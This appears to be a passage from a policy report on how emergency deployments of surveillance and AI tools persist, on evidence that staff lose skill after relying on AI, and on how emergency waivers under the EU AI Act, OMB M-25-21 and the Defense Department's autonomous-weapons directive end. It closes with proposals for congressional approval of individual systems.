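### What the three cases can and cannot show

A firm end date did not predict which system would end. France wrote the clearest end date into law and is now on its third, while Singapore set none and deleted its data. A more plausible explanation is that a system is more likely to outlast an emergency if the people running it would find it useful without one. Contact tracing data loses its value when officials stop tracing contacts, but a police force will always have crowds to watch and a health service will always have beds to manage.

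A system is also easier to keep after an emergency if it can serve other purposes. TraceTogether could do little except record who had been near whom. Foundry, by contrast, can handle almost any data, and the French software can monitor a station on an ordinary day as easily as an Olympic venue. Officials can keep such general-purpose systems by finding new uses for them, without arguing that the original emergency continues.

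Three cases cannot establish either explanation or show how often emergency systems persist. These cases are well known because something went wrong or somebody objected. Suppose governments introduce 100 systems in an emergency, and 20 outlast it. Journalists and campaigners write about 15 of those 20, but only 5 of the 80 that ended. Of the 20 published cases, 15, or 75%, will be systems that persisted, although only 20% of all the systems did.

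The NHS COVID-19 app for England and Wales, which warned people who had been near an infected user, closed on April 27, 2023. The app had stored its records of contacts on people's phones, so there was no central record that police could request or officials could use for another purpose. Millions of people had used the app, but its closure attracted a small fraction of the attention that Palantir's contract received seven months later.

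The bias can also run in the other direction, since a system may persist because nobody noticed it. This could easily happen with a database that a local council bought in April 2020 and still renews every year. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to start with a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every emergency data contract that a government signed in the spring of 2020, and find out what happened to each one.

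## Whether organisations can stop using a system they have come to rely on

Even when the law clearly requires an organisation to stop using a system, the organisation may no longer be able to do the work without it. Suppose a hospital installs software during an epidemic to sort referrals from family doctors by urgency. Nurses who used to read every referral now read only the ones the software marks as urgent, and they get slower at judging the rest. The hospital does not replace nurses who leave. Its booking system starts using the software's scores to assign appointments, so removing the scores would disrupt bookings. After three years, the referral records are in the supplier's own format, and the hospital would have to pay a fee to leave the contract early.

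Researchers have measured only some of what makes a system hard to stop using. Several teams have tested whether doctors perform worse without AI after working with it, and surveys have recorded which companies supply hospitals' AI. The claims about staffing cuts, connected software and exit costs rest mostly on reasoning and on individual cases, such as the NHS's long reliance on Palantir. These obstacles may well matter more than loss of skill, but no known study has followed a group of organisations that were forced to remove a system.

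### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, each of whom had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the team could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

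Before the AI software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

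Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, but the team had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as one would expect if luck had raised their earlier rates.

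The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less often than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look better in trials than it is, because relying on it makes doctors worse when they work without it. But a change in the patients could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. The team adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways, such as the reason for their examination, which the team did not know for more than a third of them.

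### What happened after Norwegian doctors lost the software

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but a hospital that must give up a tool needs to know how its staff will perform once it is gone. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones because the researchers counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which requires no laboratory analysis.

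| Examinations that found a growth | Poland (19 experienced doctors) | Norway (6 experienced doctors) | Norway (7 less experienced doctors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days | 27.2%, after removal | 36.3%, after removal |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once doctors have worked without AI for a while. If they are right, a hospital that removes a tool should expect performance to dip and then recover.

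The study offers only limited reassurance about experienced doctors. The software had not improved their detection rate, perhaps because some of them disliked its prompts, so they may never have come to rely on it. The study included only six of them, and its results are compatible with a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%. The seven less experienced doctors gained practice over an average of 17 months between their first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 examinations or fewer after the software was removed.

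*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors for three years at a single Japanese centre, where half the examination units had AI. The doctors switched between examinations with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors had, and their detection without AI did not decline. But here too, three years of practice could have hidden a loss of skill. In October 2026 *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. Because that study's result has so many possible explanations, it is a poor basis for predicting how a hospital would cope without a tool, though it does justify more research.

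### Accountants who could no longer do the task

In colonoscopy, the doctor still performs the whole examination and the software only adds suggestions. People may lose more skill when software does the entire task. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a company whose managers replaced a program that handled the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, with a less automated system. The accountants then found that they could no longer carry out the process themselves.

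*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains how people can lose skills without anyone noticing. People who trust a reliable program check its results less often, pay less attention to the steps of the task and stop practising them. As their skill declines, they rely on the program even more. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things."

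This is a single case, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before the company adopted the program. The company also found ways to recover. But if staff and managers can both be unaware of a loss of skill, a hospital cannot just ask them whether it is ready to give up a tool. It could learn more by switching the tool off one day a month and checking how well and how quickly staff work without it.

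### Suppliers and connected software

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) used survey answers from 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 81% used AI in 2025. Hospitals that reported any use had, on average, about nine of the 16 uses listed in the survey. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from their electronic health record supplier.

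Hospitals that used AI from their records supplier had about 2.5 more uses for AI than otherwise similar hospitals. This fits the concern that hospitals become locked in to one company, but it does not measure how hard leaving would be. Hospitals may add the supplier's AI tools because they work well with the records system, or because hospitals that are keen on AI buy it from many suppliers.

Dependence also varies with the task. Among hospitals that used AI to help read medical images, 73% got it only from companies other than their records supplier, so many of them could probably drop it without changing their records system. Among those that used AI to write messages to patients, 77% got it only from their records supplier. To measure lock-in properly, researchers would have to study hospitals that removed a tool and record the fees they paid, the connections that broke and how long the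 repairs took.

### Switching off a sepsis model

Hospitals sometimes switch a model off, and they can do it quickly. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's sepsis program after nurses complained that there were too many. The university had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked the nurses' complaint against data from four health systems, including Michigan's (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

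Michigan acted because of the workload, without waiting for proof that the program had become less accurate. Many of the additional alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But hospitals had designed their response to alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could be less useful for a patient with COVID-19.

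The pause did not last. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Michigan and three other health systems used the original program for live alerts until they adopted Epic's second version. Michigan replaced the original in November 2024, more than four years after the pause. The new version was more accurate at all four health systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

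Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, but more than 100 other health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the original in two county emergency departments during 2023. Within a six-hour window it caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, some hospitals turned the original off because it sent so many alerts, but it is unclear how many hospitals did so.

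A sepsis alert is also unusually easy to give up. Nurses and doctors watch for sepsis whether or not a program is running, so pausing the alerts left no task undone. Michigan's quick pause is therefore weak evidence about how fast a hospital could remove a tool that had taken over part of its staff's work.

### How often hospitals check the AI they use

Michigan's nurses could see there were too many alerts, but a hospital will rarely withdraw a program for failing to flag patients unless someone measures its performance.

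*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports national survey results on this question. The table covers American hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024.

| Type of check | All or most models | At least some models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 74% | 21% |
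| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 58% | 79% | 18% |

About 3% of hospitals said they did no monitoring after introducing a model, but nearly one in five could not say whether they did any, even though the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology. The share of hospitals that tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in one year.

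These figures probably make monitoring look better than it is. Only 51% of hospitals answered the survey, and they reported on their own conduct. A hospital that checks two of its ten models once a year can say that it monitors some of them. This may be why *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an August 2026 article for clinicians, can argue that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. Its claim is about tools rather than hospitals, and it sets a higher standard for what counts as a check.

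Hospitals also acquire some AI without deciding to adopt it. According to Digital Health Insights, Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, warns that suppliers are adding AI features to products hospitals already have under contract. The suppliers update these features on their own schedule, and McCaney thinks no health system can monitor them all. If a law required hospitals to stop using unreviewed AI, some would first have to find out where they had it.

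Hospitals cannot simply rely on each other's tests. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's second sepsis program, Michigan would have to send an alert whenever a patient's score reached 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until it reached 37. Yet Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that only 44% of health systems have a dedicated platform or environment for testing AI. Just over two dozen leaders took part in that survey, according to UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026).

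Monitoring leads to withdrawal only if somebody has to act on the results. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework at Stanford Health Care that requires specific actions when a system does not behave as intended. Staff monitor whether the system is running properly, how well it performs and what effect it has. Managers use the results to decide whether to update, modify or remove it.

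### A staffing example

The following numbers are invented. A hospital receives 300 referrals a day, and before an epidemic, ten nurses read 30 each. Under an emergency relaxation, the hospital adopts a triage tool that settles 120 routine referrals a day without a nurse. The hospital cuts the number of nurses reading referrals from ten to six. When the relaxation ends, the law gives the hospital 180 days to return to having a nurse read every referral. (The FDA gave manufacturers the same period to leave its pandemic rules.)

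The hospital needs four more nurses. Recruiting them takes 120 days, including the notice they must give their current employers, and training takes another 90, so they are ready on day 210, 30 days late. During those 30 days, the hospital's six nurses can read only 180 of the 300 daily referrals, leaving 120 unread each day, or 3,600 in total.

| Situation | Recruiting begins | Recruiting takes | Training takes | Ten nurses ready | Referrals unread by then |
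|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four former reviewers come back | Day 0 | 60 days | 30 days | Day 90 | 0 |
| The hospital recruits new nurses at once | Day 0 | 120 days | 90 days | Day 210 | 3,600 |
| The hospital waits to see whether the deadline will move | Day 60 | 120 days | 90 days | Day 270 | 10,800 |
| All hospitals in the region recruit at once | Day 0 | 200 days | 90 days | Day 290 | 13,200 |

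The hospital can meet the deadline only if the initial delay, recruiting and training take 180 days or less in total. If training takes 90 days, the new nurses must start by day 90. The table is optimistic because it ignores the time that experienced nurses spend training the new ones. If nurses are out of practice and read only 27 referrals a day instead of 30, the hospital needs twelve nurses, not ten.

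On day 150, the hospital can truthfully tell the health ministry that enforcing the deadline will leave 120 referrals unread every day. Some of those patients will be seriously ill, and leaving their referrals unread could easily do more harm than the tool does. The ministry would have a good reason to grant an extension, even if the tool has never passed a review.

The hospital can foresee this on day 0. If it recruits four nurses and the ministry then extends the deadline or drops the requirement, it will have spent the money for nothing. A hospital that expects an extension therefore has a reason to wait, and waiting makes the extension harder to refuse, because the number of unread referrals grows from 3,600 to 10,800. A longer deadline of 240 days would give a hospital enough time if it recruited at once, but one that waited 60 days would still finish a month late.

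The ministry could weaken the incentive to wait by requiring hospitals to advertise the posts by day 30 and refusing an extension to any that did not. It would have to be willing to enforce this, perhaps by making late hospitals pay for temporary staff. It could also limit any extension to routine referrals, so that nurses read the riskiest ones first.

Preparing when the relaxation begins would take less work. The ministry could require nurses to read a random tenth of the referrals the tool settles, without seeing the tool's answer. In this example, that is 12 referrals a day, less than half of one nurse's work. The nurses would stay in practice, and the hospital would find out how many urgent cases the tool was missing long before it had to decide whether to ask for more time.

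## Emergency exceptions in present AI rules and how they end

The ministry in the staffing example could require hospitals to start preparing for the end of a relaxation on the day it begins. Present AI rules contain few such duties. Three of these rules let officials set normal checks aside: Article 46 of the EU AI Act, a White House memorandum on AI in federal agencies, and the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. The European and military exceptions require exceptional or urgent circumstances, but federal agencies can use theirs in ordinary times.

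### How Article 46 works

The AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The company that supplies such a system must normally complete a conformity assessment first, to establish that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The EU AI Act's *Article 46* allows a derogation from this procedure, which works as follows:

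1. The national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, receives a justified request.
2. The authority decides whether there are exceptional reasons to grant it. These can concern public security, people's lives and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets.
3. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
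4. It authorises the system within its own country for a limited period, during which the conformity assessment must go ahead "without undue delay".
5. It informs the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified.
6. If another state objects, or the Commission doubts that the authorisation is lawful or that the system complies, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and then decides. The national authority must withdraw an authorisation that the Commission finds unjustified.

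The third step makes Article 46 much stricter than an American emergency use authorization (EUA), because it relaxes only the procedure and keeps the normal standard. This is awkward to apply, because the authority must decide, perhaps within days, the same question the assessment is meant to answer, and will probably have to rely on the supplier's own documents.

For many systems, the Article 46 derogation would bring more outside scrutiny than the normal route. Among the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, outside bodies currently assess only biometric ones, such as face recognition. Suppliers of the other listed systems assess themselves. A company that sells hiring software can therefore complete the normal check alone, but it would need a public authority's agreement to use the derogation. The derogation is likely to matter mainly for biometric systems and for suppliers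 whose paperwork is not ready.

Article 46 sets no maximum length for the "limited period" and no rule on extensions. The authorisation depends on an assessment being under way, so a supplier that abandons the assessment loses the justification for the authorisation. An EUA doesn't depend on a pending assessment, which is how COViage could stay on the FDA's list for years with no known clearance. A slow assessment could still prolong a European authorisation considerably, and after the first 15 days there is no set time for anyone outside the country to ask about the delay.

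For medical devices and several other kinds of product, only the derogations in the EU's older product laws apply, so a European equivalent of COViage would not use Article 46.

### The urgent route for police and civil protection

In urgent situations, police and civil protection authorities can start using a high-risk system without authorisation if there are exceptional reasons of public security, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to somebody's life or physical safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results and outputs.

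The duty to discard outputs goes further than withdrawing a product, but it cannot undo everything already done with those outputs. Suppose police use unassessed software after a bombing to rank thousands of tip-offs. The software ranks a tip-off about one man first, and officers search his flat and find stolen goods. Two weeks later the regulator refuses authorisation. The police must delete the ranking, but they still know the man's name, and Article 46 does not settle whether a court may consider the stolen goods as evidence.

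The police must request authorisation promptly, but Article 46 sets no deadline for the regulator to answer. If the regulator refuses after the investigation has ended, the refusal comes too late to stop the system's use in it. Other countries and the Commission may also find it hard to judge a police case, since the duty to inform them does not cover sensitive operational data.

### What the EU changed in 2026

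The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) left the EU AI Act's *Article 46* unchanged but postponed most of the rules to which it is an exception. Article 46 is in Section 5 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and that section has applied since August 2, 2026. The amendment delayed Sections 1 to 3, which define high-risk systems, set the requirements and impose duties on suppliers and users. Those sections will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

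Until then, the exception has almost no rule to depart from, so a government would not need Article 46 to rush a policing system into use in 2027.

The delay also affects these systems after it ends, because under the amended Act a system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit before that date can keep selling the same design without certification. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030.

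Suppose a private electricity company faces a gas shortage in February 2027 and installs an AI program that decides which districts to disconnect. The normal rule requiring an assessment takes effect that December. The company can keep using the program, and the supplier could still be selling the same unassessed design to other private companies in 2035. If the shortage had come a year later, the supplier would have needed either a finished assessment or an authorisation under Article 46, which would still have required an assessment.

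The EU justified this postponement by slow preparation, not a crisis, so it is not an emergency relaxation. But it will leave the same gap between the return of the rule and the review of what was deployed. It may also discourage improvements, since a supplier that redesigns a poor model could lose the exemption. The EU justifies the exemption by saying that suppliers need time and legal certainty, but this is a better argument for a deadline like the one for public authorities than for no deadline.

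### Waivers for US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for AI in most federal agencies. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. The memorandum was still in force in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management applied it to recruitment in *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*.

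Each agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first conclude in writing, from a risk assessment of that system, that complying would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad enough that it could cover a years-long staff shortage as well as a hurricane. The National Archives has a stricter test and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

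A waiver has no end date, but the chief AI officer must certify every year that it is still valid and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. The officer can also revoke it at any time. American presidents renew national emergencies through a similar yearly notice, and in both cases the person who made the exception decides whether to keep it. No one outside the agency has to approve a waiver, but the officer must report it to OMB within 30 days, with the evidence for it, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

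A waiver can also remove the evidence needed to end it. If the officer waives both testing and monitoring for a program that flags suspicious benefit claims, the agency may have no figures on wrongly flagged people when the yearly certification is due, which would make it easy to certify that nothing had gone wrong.

M-25-21 is clearer than the EU amendment about what happens to systems already in use. It applies to existing as well as new AI, and requires agencies to safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. When an officer revokes a waiver, the agency must therefore make the system meet the waived requirement or stop using it. The memorandum also directs agencies to plan how they would discontinue a system that performs badly, and suggests contract terms that prevent dependence on one supplier.

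Agencies do not need a waiver to skip these practices for some AI. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts pilot programs of "limited scale and duration" without defining either limit. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, and people should be able to opt out where possible.

### Homeland Security's broader waiver

In September 2026 a new directive at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) widened its chief AI officer's power to grant waivers. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), the officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans, one of which covers improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's future behaviour. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice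 to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

The directive requires waivers to be consistent with the law and governmentwide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks a competent officer could easily explain away any conflict. The condition should still have some effect when DHS waives a practice that M-25-21 requires, because the yearly certification and public summary then apply. It probably has less effect when DHS waives its own bans, which M-25-21 does not require. The critics' objection is therefore strongest for waivers of those bans, which are also the waivers that matter most.

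DHS has used a tighter design before. HSToday reported that the department's 2023 policy on face recognition let the chief information officer provisionally approve a use in urgent circumstances, but required steps towards full compliance to begin within 30 days. The policy did not require the emergency use to end.

### The urgent-need waiver for autonomous weapons

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review to the standard process for certain autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. Three must approve it again before the military fields it, with the acquisition chief replacing the research chief. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

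The summary mentions no end date for the waiver and no later review. A late review would also fit poorly with the procedure, because the two approvals are tied to the decisions to develop and field a weapon, and a weapon in use under a waiver is past both. Suppose the Deputy Secretary waives the review in wartime for a drone that selects its own targets. When the war ends, the drone is in service and its crews have trained on it. Neither decision is pending, so nothing obviously brings the drone back to the panel.

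Congress now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state its expected duration. The committees can ask questions when that period ends, but the waiver does not expire automatically.

The directive may already have changed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The yearly review concerns the directive as a whole, so it need not include weapons that received waivers.

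### The five questions

The table applies the five questions to each of the three rules. The weapons column is based on the version of the directive in force before the update the president ordered.

| Question | Article 46 of the EU AI Act | Agency waiver under M-25-21 | Urgent-need waiver for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends it? | The end of a "limited period" of no fixed length, or withdrawal | Revocation by the chief AI officer | No end date known |
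| Who may renew it? | No rule | The chief AI officer, by certifying it each year | No rule known |
| What happens to systems in use? | They must complete the normal assessment. If the regulator refuses an urgent request, police must stop and discard outputs | They must comply once the waiver ends, or the agency must stop using them | No rule known |
| What evidence must someone gather? | The conformity assessment | A risk assessment before the waiver, then whatever monitoring the officer has not waived | A reason and a description of the weapon, for Congress |
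| Who checks? | The national regulator, then the Commission and other states | The chief AI officer, who informs OMB and usually the public | The Deputy Secretary. The department informs the defence committees |

None of the rules compared here contains a true sunset clause. Article 46 of the EU AI Act comes closest, because the permission is supposed to last only as long as the normal conformity assessment takes. It also provides for the strongest evidence, although for most Annex III systems that evidence will be the supplier's assessment of its own product.

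### Known uses

There has been little reason to use Article 46 so far because the rules it allows exceptions to do not yet apply. The first test of its time limit is very unlikely to come before December 2027.

Agency waivers also seem rare. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to bring their high-impact AI into line with M-25-21 or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and found that most mentioned no waivers in their public lists of AI uses. The Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in use. It waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that draws lessons from searches of documents. But the department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it needed no waiver.

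Some agencies had other ways to avoid the requirements, and some were late, so a low number of waivers does not mean that agencies complied.

| Agency | What it did around the April 2026 deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the required practices for 90 high-impact uses, and moved four others back to development or retired them |
| Labor | Said it had paused or stopped every use that fell short |
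| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system. Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its independent review as unfinished |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and others | Posted no updated list |

Reclassification may be correct. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which may well not be the principal basis for any important decision. But reclassifying a system frees an agency from all the practices at once, while a waiver has to name the practices it removes and needs a yearly certification, so officials who want less scrutiny would do better to reclassify. In August 2026 the personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls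 outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

The four systems at Veterans Affairs, about 4% of the 94 high-impact uses the department had deployed, are more encouraging because they suggest that a deadline combined with a duty to stop can take AI out of use. It is unclear whether they had performed badly or just lacked paperwork, and some may return. Waivers should be easier to count accurately in later lists, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report them.

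The record is thinner for autonomous weapons. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that some had received waivers. In 2023 it was still unclear whether any weapon had gone through the review. The newer notices go to congressional committees, so the department could grant a waiver today without the public knowing.

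### Approval by Congress, one system at a time

A proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, would take some of these decisions away from the executive branch. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, suggests that Congress first list protected uses for which AI would be illegal by default, perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations. To get an exception, the president would send Congress a description of a particular system, including its test results, safeguards, permitted users and any changes operators might later make. Congress would negotiate the terms and pass an ordinary law allowing only that system. The law could set an expiry date, require regular reports and cancel the approval if the agency broke a condition.

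O'Keefe is mainly concerned about abuse of power. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, but an AI system might obey every instruction and could eventually do the work of a whole department. The Senate already confirms the heads of departments, so O'Keefe thinks Congress should also examine AI systems that may come to matter as much. O'Keefe also argues that Congress can judge a finished system from its test results, even though it cannot foresee every choice that goes into building one.

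The proposal would also improve how exceptions end. If each approval covers one named system, good average results across a whole relaxation cannot justify keeping a bad product. When the approval expires, use of that system ends too. An agency that wanted to keep using it would have to reapply with evidence of how it had worked.

O'Keefe considers the objection that Congress is too divided and lacks the expertise for this job, and that its failures would leave the government unable to use good technology. In response, O'Keefe suggests a new research office for Congress, with technical staff for each party. That would help with expertise, but not much with division. For example, Congress knew a great deal about section 702 by 2026 and still let it lapse.

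In a crisis, approval in advance may also take too long. Congress needed six weeks to pass the PATRIOT Act, and hospitals in March 2020 could not have waited six weeks for respirators. If Congress voted within days, its members would have little time to read the test results, and having them review those results is the main reason to require their approval. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that crises can overcome Congress's inertia and cites two large spending laws from the pandemic, but both passed in 2021, at least a year after the pandemic began.

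Two features of O'Keefe's plan would reduce the delay. Agencies could develop and test systems for protected uses without approval, so a tested system might be ready before a foreseeable emergency. Congress would also approve some less dangerous classes of AI in advance, possibly including "narrow" systems built for one task. Many crisis tools would fit that description, probably including the French software that scans for abandoned bags and forbidden movements. If Congress approved narrow systems in advance, the plan would not delay such tools, but it would not control them either.

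### Immediate use with a firm end

Combining the congressional vote O'Keefe describes with the urgent route in Article 46 would also save time. An agency could start using a system at once, but its permission would expire after a fixed period unless Congress approved the system.

If Congress takes 45 days to decide, an agency that must wait for approval goes without the system for that whole time. With a 30-day provisional permission, the agency can use the system immediately but must stop for the last 15 days before the vote. A 60-day permission avoids the interruption but gives staff twice as long to start relying on a system that Congress may reject. If Congress never votes, use ends when the permission expires, and the system's supporters have to find the votes to restart it. The law would also have to forbid a second provisional permission for the same system, or the agency could renew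 its own exception every month or two.

This design still relies on the agency to stop when the time runs out. *AI policy must fail gracefully* warns against laws that work only if the executive branch cooperates. It supports a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. If the Labor Department has not decided an employee's retaliation complaint within 180 days, the bill would let the employee go to federal court, so the department could delay the case but not block it by failing to act.

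Legislators could give agency waivers a similar backstop. A waiver would lapse on its anniversary unless the chief AI officer had published a new justification, and anyone affected by the system could then ask a court to order the agency to stop. Asterisk concedes that spreading authority this way can slow good policies as well as bad ones. Here the delay should be modest, since an officer with good reasons only has to publish them on time. The greater danger is that an officer will meet the deadline with a hasty justification that contains almost nothing. Requiring recent test results in each justification would make that harder and would also prevent an officer from waiving the monitoring along with everything else.
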